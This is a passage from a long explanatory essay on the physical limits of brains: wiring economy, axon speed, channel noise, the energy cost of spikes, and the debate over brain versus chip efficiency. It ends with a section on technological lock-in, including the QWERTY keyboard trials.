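| Puxeddu and colleagues | Whole mammalian brain | 1.16 | × 2.2 |

The lower figure for the cerebellum suggests that the exponent depends on how a tissue is connected as well as on its size. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* goes further and argues that white matter follows no universal rule. It derives the relationship between white and gray matter from how the cortex folds instead of from a general principle of least wiring.

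The share of white matter rises a great deal as brains get larger, whatever the exact rule. White matter makes up about 8 per cent of the cortical hemisphere in a mouse and 34 per cent in a baboon, based on volumes measured by Ventura-Antunes and colleagues. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* puts it at about 40 per cent of the human brain.

### How primates fit in more neurons

Two brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons, as Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Not All Brains Are Made the Same*, emphasised. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, helped develop a method for counting them. It turns brain tissue into an even soup of cell nuclei, so that counting the neurons' nuclei in a few drops gives an estimate for the whole. These are some of the figures that she and her colleagues obtained for a single cortical hemisphere:

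| Species | Grey matter (mm³) | White matter (mm³) | Neurons (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 107 | 9 | 7 |
| Agouti (rodent) | 2,608 | 673 | 56 |
| Capybara (rodent) | 16,897 | 4,987 | 153 |
| Goeldi's marmoset | 3,125 | 1,413 | 179 |
| Bonnet macaque | 13,220 | 9,114 | 830 |
| Baboon | 33,910 | 17,814 | 1,420 |

The marmoset has more cortical neurons than the capybara, but less than a fifth as much grey matter and less than a third as much white matter to connect them. In rodents, neurons become larger and more widely spaced as their number rises, while in primates their density hardly changes. As a result, doubling the number of neurons makes the cortex, including its white matter, about 3.1 times as large in rodents but only twice as large in primates. The white matter alone grows fourfold in rodents and 2.1-fold in primates.

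If the rodent rule held for cortices much larger than the capybara's, a rodent with as many cortical neurons as a baboon would need a cortex about 17 times as large as the baboon's. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues also estimate that a smaller fraction of cortical neurons send axons through the white matter in a primate than in a rodent with a similar number of neurons.

The counts for individual species are less certain than the overall trends, since some come from a single animal. In these data, the long-tailed macaque has almost the same volume of grey matter as the bonnet macaque but less than half as many neurons, at 401 million. Humans seem to follow the primate pattern. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex.

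Primates therefore show that the rodent way of adding neurons isn't a physical limit. Neurons can be packed even more densely than in primates. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Nobody knows what prevents large rodents from packing their neurons more densely, or whether they would benefit. The cause could be a historical limit, or it could be a trade-off, because small neurons may conduct more slowly or receive fewer connections.

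### Could the parts be better placed?

A brain can also save wire by keeping its most closely connected parts together. In 1994 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak tested this on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. He compared all 39,916,800 possible orders of its 11 ganglia, or clusters of neurons, keeping every connection the same, and found that the actual order needed the least wire. He called this component placement optimisation.

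Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, calculated the positions that would minimise wire for 279 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Most of the real neurons were close to these positions, but minimising wire did not explain why the neurons form ganglia. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2007), in *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans*, propose that only part of the network is optimally wired and that this part determines where the neurons lie.

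The strongest evidence against optimal placement comes from *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* (Kaiser and Hilgetag, 2006), published in the same year as the study by Chen and colleagues. Kaiser and Hilgetag analysed 2,402 connections among 95 areas of macaque cortex and 2,105 connections among 277 worm neurons. Their program repeatedly exchanged the positions of three areas or neurons and measured the total length of wire. At first it sometimes accepted a longer total, so it could escape local optima that would stop an adaptive walk. It found arrangements that needed 32 per cent less wire in the macaque and 48 per cent less in the worm, with every connection intact.

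Exchanging just two areas shortened the macaque's wiring in 29 per cent of cases, so its layout isn't a local optimum for wire length. But such an exchange may not have been an easy step for evolution, because no known mutation makes two areas of cortex change places, and the areas differ greatly in size. The primary visual cortex covers about 1,200 square millimetres, while some other areas cover about 50. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed only areas of nearly equal size to change places, the reduction in wire length was smaller, at 12.5 per cent.

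The macaque's layout is still economical compared with a random one. Every arrangement in a sample of random rearrangements needed at least 14 per cent more wire than the real brain. The disagreement with the earlier studies also comes partly from scale. Those studies compared a few ganglia or neighbouring areas, and Kaiser and Hilgetag confirmed that 11 areas at the front of the macaque cortex are optimally placed among themselves. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* later tested the connectomes, or maps of brain connections, of 280 people and found that none had an optimal arrangement of the whole network.

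### Long links and short paths

Kaiser and Hilgetag suggest that brains use extra wire to reduce the number of steps between distant parts. More than 10 per cent of the macaque connections they studied link areas over 40 millimetres apart, where the greatest possible distance is 69 millimetres. The researchers built comparison networks with the same positions and number of connections, but used only the shortest links available. These networks used up to 90 per cent less wire, but signals needed more steps to cross them.

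In a ring of 1,000 neurons, each connected to the five nearest on either side, a signal needs 100 steps to reach the opposite side. One long connection between two opposite neurons reduces this to a single step for that pair and shortens the paths between neurons near its two ends. Networks with mostly local connections and a few such shortcuts are called small-world networks. Fewer steps mean less delay and fewer chances to lose a signal. A single synapse can fail to transmit 50 to 90 per cent of the time, though neurons usually combine signals from many synapses.

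In 2012 Edward Bullmore and Olaf Sporns argued that brains generally balance the need to limit wiring against the benefits of efficient communication. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* fits this idea. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* found that neither minimal wiring nor the cells' developmental ancestry was enough to explain which neurons connect.

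This trade-off explains why brains have long links, but not why their parts are badly placed. When Kaiser and Hilgetag rearranged the macaque cortex, they kept all the links, so the number of steps stayed the same. The extra 32 per cent of wire must therefore have another cause. Some of it follows from the sizes of the areas, and some may be useful for connections the calculation left out, such as those between the cortex and the thalamus. Kaiser and Hilgetag also mention the brain's evolutionary history, and the orderly way the cortex grows in the embryo may prevent areas from moving. The position of cortical areas is thus a plausible historical limit, but nobody has shown that an embryo could build the layout that uses less wire, or that this layout would work as well.

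### What recent connectomes add

Researchers can use newer maps to ask how much of a brain's wiring follows from economy. *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (2024) compared connectomes from three organisms with random networks. One set of random networks preserved both the number of connections each neuron had and the total length of wire. In these networks, the chance of a connection falls with distance roughly as e<sup>−d/d₀</sup>, where d is the distance and d₀ sets how quickly the chance falls. Both restrictions were necessary to reproduce the main features of the real networks. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* applies a similar rule to the connections between regions of the fly brain.

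These models show that distance shapes the network, but not that the network is the best one possible. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* compares the fly's visual wiring with altered versions that perform the same task. Some altered versions were more accurate, but they had many more long connections and used much more wire. The fly's own wiring performed comparatively well for the amount of wire it used, as one would expect from a trade-off between accuracy and wiring.

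Distance seems to matter more in larger brains. Puxeddu and colleagues divided each mammal's network into modules, groups of closely connected regions, and found that larger brains had more compact modules and that communication between their regions depended more on distance. They inferred bundles of fibres from the movement of water in scans and didn't trace individual axons, but studies that trace axons with dyes also suggest that distance matters more in larger brains. *spatial embedding and wiring cost constrain the functional layout* reports that long connections within the cortex are proportionally fewer and much weaker in macaques than in mice. It predicts that they could be weaker still in humans, which might leave the human brain more vulnerable to diseases that disconnect distant regions.

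It isn't obvious which quantity a brain's wiring should minimise. *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks* (2025) found that minimising surface area predicts the branching angles of many physical networks much better than minimising length or volume does. This is plausible for neurons, since surface area determines how much membrane a neuron has to build and maintain. A branch that looks wasteful when only length is measured could therefore be economical.

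### Which limits would a machine share?

Any three-dimensional machine faces the same shortage of space. The number of possible connections between parts grows as the square of the number of parts, and each wire takes up space. Adding parts also increases the average distance between them unless the parts shrink. Better materials can only postpone these problems.

The best share of wire, three-fifths, depends on how an unmyelinated axon conducts. If speed is proportional to diameter to the power p, the same equations give a best share of 3p/(2 + p). For a bare axon p is 1/2, which gives 3/5. In an optical fibre speed barely depends on thickness, so p is close to zero and the best fibre is the thinnest one that works. The skull limits only animals, although a machine the size of a building has to send its signals further.

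Computer chips share several of the brain's wiring problems. Halving the width and height of a copper wire at least quadruples its resistance per millimetre. The delay along a wire without amplifiers grows roughly with the square of its length. Chip designers therefore use thicker wires for long connections and divide them with amplifiers, which take up space and use energy. *Placement and routing optimization in the brain* (Chen and Chklovskii, 2006) applied chip-design methods to *C. elegans* and predicted the positions of its cell bodies reasonably well from its connections.

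Artificial neural networks don't need a physical wire for each connection, since a computer can store the connections as numbers. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* gives these networks a wiring cost by assigning each neuron a position and multiplying the strength of each connection by its length. In an ordinary network without positions, the burden falls on the hardware, which has to move the numbers between memory and processors.

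Relative to the speed of its parts, a data centre is much more spread out than the brain. Light in glass fibre travels roughly two million times as fast as signals in the fastest axons and covers 100 metres in about half a microsecond, but a processor running at 2 gigahertz completes 1,000 cycles in that time. A neuron can fire only a few times while a signal crosses the cortex along its fastest axons.

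Engineers can also design networks in which computers share connections in a way that neurons can't. Linking 1,000 computers directly to one another would take 499,500 cables, but linking each one to a central switch takes only 1,000. The switch reads the address on each message and sends it to the right computer, whereas an axon delivers its signals to the same synapses every time. With shared cables, though, messages have to wait when too many need the same one.

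## Neurons as a material: speed, firing rate and noise

Computer wires carry signals more than a million times as fast as the fastest axons. Moving the brain's parts closer together would hardly narrow this gap, because it comes from the material. Neurons signal by letting ions (charged atoms) pass through proteins in a thin fatty membrane. This limits how fast, how often and how reliably they can signal, though some animals achieve much higher speeds than others with the same material.

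### How a spike travels

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid around it. Pumps in the membrane maintain this difference by moving sodium ions out and potassium ions in, using ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins with a pore that can open and close. When the voltage at one point rises far enough, the sodium channels there open and sodium rushes in, producing a pulse of voltage called an action potential, or spike. Current from the spike spreads along the axon and opens the next channels, so the spike is renewed as it travels. Zimmer (2008) compares it to a wave moving across a stadium.

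The sodium channels shut in about a millisecond, potassium flows out and the voltage falls back. The channels can't reopen for a short time, which stops the spike from travelling backward and limits a neuron to about 1,000 spikes a second.

A spike travels slowly because its current has to charge each patch of membrane, and then proteins there have to change shape. A thicker axon resists the current less, so the next patch charges sooner. The computer models in *Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves* (2025) follow the usual rules that speed rises with the square root of diameter in bare axons and in proportion to diameter in myelinated ones. Their constants give a speed of about 0.4 metres per second for a bare axon 0.8 micrometres thick and about 86 for a myelinated fibre 20 micrometres thick. Measured speeds in the retina are near the low end of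 this range. *Saltatory axonal conduction in the avian retina* reports averages from 0.65 metres per second in mice, whose retinal axons are bare, to 2.07 in pigeons.

The main part of the modelled spike lasts 0.2 milliseconds in the bare axon and 0.05 milliseconds in the myelinated one. At the speeds above, it occupies less than 0.1 millimetres of the bare axon but about 4 millimetres of the myelinated one.

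### The squid's thick axons and the vertebrates' insulation

Under the square-root rule, that bare axon would have to be 25², or 625, times as thick for its signals to travel 25 times as fast. It would grow from 0.8 micrometres to half a millimetre, and its cross-section would be 390,000 times as large.

Squid evolved this solution. The giant axons that trigger their escape jet are half a millimetre or more across and conduct at about 20 metres per second, roughly twice what the models' constants predict for an axon of that size. A squid has room for a few of these axons, but a brain could not fit enough of them to connect millions of neurons.

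Vertebrates insulated their axons instead. Support cells wrap an axon in many layers of myelin, leaving short gaps called nodes of Ranvier. The wrapping reduces both the leakage of current and the charge needed to change the voltage, so current reaches the next node quickly. The axon regenerates the spike only at the nodes. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025) explains that a spike's speed depends on the distance between nodes and the time each node takes to fire. Thicker fibres have nodes further apart, so their spikes travel faster. In the models, a myelinated fibre only 2.4 micrometres thick matches the speed of a bare axon half a millimetre thick, and more than 40,000 such fibres would fit in the bare axon's cross-section.

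The square-root rule has exceptions. In the bare axons of the hawkmoth *Manduca*, speed seems to rise with diameter to the power of 0.64, according to *Neural bottlenecks* (2025). With that exponent, a 25-fold gain in speed would need an axon about 150 times as thick. In very fine bare axons of vertebrates, speed may even rise in direct proportion to diameter, according to *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons*.

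Myelin also speeds up thin axons less than thick ones. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* simulated axons that link the two halves of a mouse's brain, and found speeds of about 0.56 metres per second with myelin and 0.37 without. At these speeds, a signal would take 364 milliseconds with myelin and 541 without to travel 200 millimetres, the length of a long connection in a human brain. These delays help explain why large brains also have thick fibres.

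Myelin is clearly the better design for speed in a small space, but squid aren't known to have it. Some shrimps, copepods and earthworms have independently evolved similar sheaths, so neither physics nor being an invertebrate rules it out. Nobody knows what has kept squid from evolving it. The first thin, patchy wrapping would have had to be useful by itself. *Proposed evolutionary changes in the role of myelin* suggests that early myelin saved energy and only later served speed, but the data were too sparse to test this. The squid's giant axon already made its escape jet fast, which may have removed much of the pressure to improve further. If so, the giant axon is a local peak, though the less fit intermediate forms that would surround it haven't been identified.

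Even in the giant axon, selection hasn't pushed speed to the maximum. *Regulatory Evolution and Voltage-Gated Ion Channel Expression in Squid Axon* calculates that speed would peak at a sodium conductance of 465 millisiemens per square centimetre, but the squid's axon has 120. Extra channels let in more sodium for the pumps to remove, so a squid may gain little overall from more speed.

A biologist who had studied only squid could easily conclude that nerves must be very thick to carry fast signals. Similarly, some limits of the vertebrate brain may seem to be set by physics only because no other known lineage has evolved a way around them.

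### Chance at the synapse

Most neurons pass signals on at chemical synapses. A spike arrives at the end of the axon and opens calcium channels. The calcium causes vesicles, tiny packets of a chemical transmitter, to fuse with the membrane and release the transmitter into a narrow gap. The transmitter crosses the gap and opens ion channels in the next neuron. This usually takes between half a millisecond and a few milliseconds.

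Vesicle fusion is partly random, so single synapses often fail to transmit a spike. *Diurnal changes in the efficiency of information transmission at a sensory synapse* describes this noise as an inevitable result of random vesicle release. Spikes add some noise too. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* explains that small differences in their shape change how much calcium enters, and that small synapses amplify the effect.

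Electrical synapses are faster than chemical ones because channels join the two neurons directly, letting current flow across with almost no delay. But the signal usually weakens as it crosses, whereas a chemical synapse can amplify it or turn excitation in one neuron into inhibition in the next. Vertebrates use both kinds, so the delay at chemical synapses looks like a trade-off rather than a historical limit.

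### What a spike costs

The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy (MacVicar, Wicki-Stordeur and Bernier, 2017, *The cost of communication in the brain*). In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated how the grey matter of a rat uses energy, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second. According to *Synapses*, they attributed 47 per cent to spikes, 34 per cent to the currents that synapses set off in receiving neurons, and 13 per cent to keeping cells at their resting voltage.

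Later work lowered the estimated share of energy that spikes use. Attwell and Laughlin had based their estimate for a spike on the squid giant axon, where the sodium and potassium channels are open at the same time for much of the spike and the two flows partly cancel. In mammals the flows overlap much less. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, reports that only 25 per cent more sodium enters than the theoretical minimum. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* adds that the early budgets also assumed too low a chance of transmitter release, and so underestimated the energy synapses use. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives a revised budget in which spikes use 22 per cent, resting voltages 20 per cent and the currents in receiving neurons about half.

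In 2003, Peter Lennie used the earlier figures to estimate that the human cortex has enough energy for perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of its neurons to be highly active at once. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* cites his estimate of 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, which includes the synaptic activity the spike causes. The revised energy figures make his exact percentage doubtful, but neurons do fire far less often than their channels allow. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives rates of 0.15 to 16 spikes a second in rodents, with averages of 1.5 to 4.

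A rough calculation shows why. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* reports that about 45 per cent of the brain's baseline energy goes on processes other than signalling. Suppose half of the brain's energy use is fixed and half rises in proportion to firing rate. If every neuron fired ten times as often, the brain would use 5.5 times as much energy, or 110 per cent of what the whole body uses now.

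This limit is a trade-off, because an animal with more food could fuel more spikes. It also favours codes that use few spikes. A spike from a neuron that rarely fires carries more information than one from a neuron that fires constantly, so a population of rarely firing neurons can send the same information with less energy.

### How thin can an axon be?

Thinner axons would save space and energy, but ion channels open and close partly at random. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give a formula for the resulting noise. If there are N channels and each is open with probability p, the typical fluctuation in the current, as a fraction of its average, is

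√((1 − p) / Np).

If each channel is open 1 per cent of the time, the fluctuation is about a tenth of the average current with 10,000 channels and as large as the average with 100.

A thin axon has few channels in each stretch of membrane, and each open channel changes the voltage more because there is less membrane to charge. If the axon is thin enough, one sodium channel that opens by chance can set off its neighbours and start a false spike, one that the neuron did not send. Such fine axons are hard to record from, so Faisal and Laughlin (2002) simulated their channels individually in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*. *Axon size matters* reports that in their fuller 2005 study with John White, the rate of false spikes rose exponentially as the axon became thinner.

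BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* lists a critical diameter of 0.15 micrometres for the axon of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the mammalian cortex. For a squid axon, the same entry gives 0.3 micrometres in one place and 0.2 in another. Above the critical diameter, noise still makes the timing of spikes vary. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (2007) concludes that axons wider than 0.5 micrometres conduct reliably, while *Solving difficult problems creatively* gives 1 micrometre as the diameter at which noise stops mattering.

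Many axons in the cortex are only about 0.3 micrometres thick, so halving their diameter would bring them to the critical value. They would then take up a quarter of the space, but their signals would be noisier and about 30 per cent slower. Shrinking other parts of the neuron causes similar problems. In the simulations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired more than 10 false spikes a second, and those less than 2 micrometres across fired about 30. They also seemed too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power their spikes.

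Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* suggests that axons may already be at or close to their physical limit. That is probably right for axons that carry spikes, since the 2005 study found that changing membrane and channel properties made little difference to the critical diameter. But the limit is specific to the material. Metal wires in chips are much thinner than 0.15 micrometres and don't produce false spikes. Some soil bacteria build protein filaments that conduct electrons over a few micrometres, so living cells can make a kind of wire. Nobody has shown that a neuron could use one, or how a nervous system could change step by step from using ions to using electrons.

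### Information lost in the retina

Noise can destroy information that an animal has already collected. The spikes of a single ganglion cell in the retina reveal a faint spot of light about as well as the animal's behaviour does, which suggests that the brain loses little of what the eye sends it. But an ideal observer using the light that reaches the photoreceptors would detect much fainter spots. Researchers recorded from successive cells in a mammalian retina and traced most of the retina's loss to its two layers of synapses, where sensitivity fell roughly fourfold across each.

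Synapses aren't always the main cause of noise or lost information. *Temporal information loss in the macaque early visual system* compared signals and noise at several stages, from the absorption of light to the monkeys' choices. Information about slow flicker disappeared mainly between the cones and the thalamus, and information about fast flicker mainly within the cones. *Cross-synaptic synchrony and transmission of signal and noise across the mouse retina* found that, in near-darkness, most of the noise in one important pathway came from the rods rather than the synapse being studied.

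Synapses can also be very reliable. *A heterogeneous population code at the first synapse of vision* (2026) measured the output of cones in living animals and found it ten times less variable than if each vesicle had fused independently at random. Over 40 milliseconds, a single synapse had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 90, roughly matching the combined input that one large ganglion cell receives from some 500 bipolar cells.

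So evolution can make synapses far more reliable than most of those in the brain. Perhaps it doesn't do so more often because each further gain in reliability takes more energy than the last. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) modelled signals carried by ion channels and found that a particular number of channels gives the most information per unit of energy. A simplified version of their argument shows why there is an optimum. Suppose that N channels carry ½ log₂(1 + N) bits, that each channel uses one unit of energy, and that keeping the cell alive uses 100 units.

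| Channels | Bits | Energy | Bits per 1,000 units of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 104 | 11 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 140 | 19 |
| 400 | 4.3 | 500 | 9 |

A cell with very few channels uses nearly all its energy to stay alive, while one with very many uses a lot of extra energy for small gains in precision. The optimal number of channels is higher if maintaining the cell takes more energy. It also depends on how reliable the cell's input is, because if the input is noisy, the extra precision mostly goes into transmitting noise. A cone's output is the only record of the light it caught, so a good synapse is worth more energy there than in a cortical neuron that combines thousands of inputs.

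### Is the brain near the limit of efficiency?

In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than such limits require. The engineer Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within about a factor of ten of these limits, given its size.

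A bit stored with energy close to Landauer's minimum flips at random almost half the time, so Cannell uses 0.1 electronvolts per bit for rough work and 1 electronvolt, about fifty times the minimum, for reliable work. He then treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each using this energy to pass a bit on. By this estimate, sending one bit reliably over a millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (10<sup>−13</sup> joules), which is close to what the wires in chips use. He estimates 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's axons and dendrites together.

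Synapses add a similar amount, which Cannell estimates at 0.1 to 1 watt. He treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier that needs up to 100,000 charge carriers to reach 8-bit precision. He puts the brain's actual power use at 10 watts, which leaves little room for improvement.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) rejects every step of the argument. Storing a bit reliably takes more energy than kT ln 2, but a machine can in principle recover most of it, so erasing the bit still has to release only kT ln 2. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analogue estimate. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

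Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. That restriction makes his claim much weaker, because it depends on what engineers can build and no longer follows from thermodynamics alone.

Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), argues that the claim fails even for ordinary wires. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires, so they lose roughly 500,000 times more energy in their wires than they have to. Tiny voltage converters or a different kind of switch could in principle avoid this, though Byrnes doubts manufacturers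 will manage it soon. He considers the match between Cannell's formula and real chips a coincidence. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* also models the losses as coming from charging wires, not from a chain of tiles.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, organised a prize for the best technical criticism of it. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he wrote that the debate had made him much more sceptical and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman, but physicists had already reached similar conclusions. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected sending a bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limits, though he noted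 that cells make proteins very efficiently. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes near Landauer's limit.

How efficient a spike looks depends heavily on the limit it is compared with. *Energetic Constraints* puts the energy of a single spike at 119 million ATP molecules, or about 10<sup>−11</sup> joules, which is more than three billion times Landauer's minimum for one bit. A cortical neuron has about 40 millimetres of axon on average, by the counts of Chklovskii and colleagues, so the spike uses about 250 femtojoules per millimetre, only 2.5 times Cannell's figure for a reliable wire. The brain therefore looks efficient next to today's wires, but the critics are right that those wires are far from a physical limit.

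### Comparing brains with processors

The same calculation gives one of the few fair comparisons between neurons and chips. If a spike carries about one bit, axons and chip wires use broadly similar amounts of energy to move a bit over a millimetre, but the axon is at least a million times slower.

Comparisons of total computing power are much less reliable. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* compares the brain's 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events a second with the 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> arithmetic operations a second of an RTX 4090, a graphics processor from 2022. A reply points out that the processor reaches this speed only when it multiplies large, full blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's events are scattered among synapses that are mostly silent. A commenter on the prize raised the deeper problem that a processor's rating gives the exact number of operations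 it will complete, but no measurable performance follows from a number of synaptic events. A fair test would compare the energy the two systems use, including the energy for memory, to do the same task equally well.

Fetching data from memory can account for most of the total energy. Cannell calculates that a graphics processor simulating a network the size of the brain would have to fetch about 10<sup>15</sup> bits from memory 3 centimetres away at every step. At his figure of 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, this takes 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. This assumes that the processor runs only one copy of the network, since many copies could share each fetch. The brain stores its connection strengths in the synapses that use them, so it doesn't have to move them.

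Even if the brain were as energy-efficient as possible, it wouldn't be as fast, small or capable as possible. Cannell himself estimates that its radius is probably about ten times larger than its components require, partly because a smaller brain would be harder to cool. Capability also depends on how much energy a system can use. One participant in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* argued that it would hardly matter if a machine that matched a person used a thousand times the brain's power. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour to run.

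Chips may also become more efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach, and about a millionfold if it came close to Landauer's limit.

Using more energy can also increase speed. Cannell estimates that a machine with the brain's efficiency and number of synapses would use 10 watts at the brain's top rate of about 1,000 steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. The 10-megawatt machine would become hotter than the surface of the sun. But the 10-kilowatt machine would run a thousand times as fast as a brain and give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a 2021 graphics processor, which a heatsink and fans can cool.

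## Keyboards, railways and processors: lock-in in engineered technology

Engineers design processors partly to suit older machines, programs and skills, although comparisons with neurons treat processors as examples of what engineers can build when they are free to choose. Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan ahead, pay for prototypes that fail and copy their rivals. Economists and computer scientists disagree about how often these advantages let engineers abandon an early choice.

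### How the first few buyers can decide the winner

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns: each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

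Suppose that buyers choose between technologies A and B. Each buyer's favourite is worth 10 units to them and the other 7.5, and each technology gains 1 unit for every buyer who has already adopted it. At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls as if decided by coin tosses. But once A is three adopters ahead, the extra 3 units outweigh the 2.5 by which some buyers prefer B. From then on everyone buys A, and its lead can only grow. B can win in the same way. On average the market locks in after nine buyers, and in one case out of four it locks in after the first three.

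Without increasing returns, the order in which adopters arrive hardly matters, because the random differences average out and each technology ends up with about half the market. With increasing returns, even a technology that starts with an advantage can lose. If B's supporters choose A once it leads by three adopters, but A's supporters choose B only once it leads by six, A still loses one time in three.

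The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose that all buyers are alike, and that A is worth 10 units plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 9 plus 2 for each. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone else. The 21st buyer gets 30 units from A, but would have got 49 from B if the first 20 had chosen it. Nobody gains by switching alone, because B is worth only 9 without other users. Arthur describes the buyers' choices as a search procedure, and in this example the search has stopped at a local peak.

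However, the model leaves out prices and promotion. A discount of just over 1 unit for the first buyer would have given B the whole market. Once A has 20 users, B's maker would have to pay the next 11 buyers about 121 units in total before B became attractive without a subsidy. It could then recover that money by charging the following 11 buyers for B's growing advantage. If a better technology is losing, someone therefore has a reason to subsidise it, provided they recognise that it is better and can afford the early losses.

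### What the QWERTY trials found

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. In the early 1870s Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the letters on his typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often when they rose in quick succession. The arms maker Remington then began to produce the machine.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that chance played a large part in QWERTY's success. At the start of the 1880s the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and one rival layout had a middle row of the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words. But when touch typing appeared late in the decade, typists learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers then had a reason to buy QWERTY machines, and new typists had a reason to learn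 the layout. Typists could not easily switch to another layout, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so by 1905 the main rivals also offered QWERTY.

David called this the wrong system, partly because of a trial by the US Navy in 1944. It tested a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s, and the Navy reported that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was hardly any evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They retold the argument in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), where they describe finding a copy of the Navy's report in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. They also describe several later trials:

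| Trial | Training on Dvorak's layout | Speed compared with the typists' old QWERTY speed |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% faster |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | Over 100 hours | About equal |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% faster |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | At least 2.4% slower |

The Navy's result is the least reliable. The 14 typists in its Dvorak group started at only 32 words a minute, although their dexterity was above average, so practice on any keyboard would probably have helped them. Another 18 typists practised on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent. But the report measured their gain from the average of their first four tests to the average of their last four, while it compared only the first and last tests for the Dvorak group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early scores alone cut the QWERTY group's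 measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the trial himself.

The 1956 trial, which Earle Strong ran for the US government, had better controls. After ten typists had regained their old speed on Dvorak's layout, they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government not to switch. But all 20 had learned on QWERTY, so the trial tested whether retraining was worthwhile, not which layout is better for beginners.

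A simulation of expert typing avoids this problem. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, found that Dvorak's layout was only about 5 per cent faster than QWERTY. Someone who types for two hours a day would save just under six minutes. If retraining took 100 hours, recovering that time would take more than four working years.

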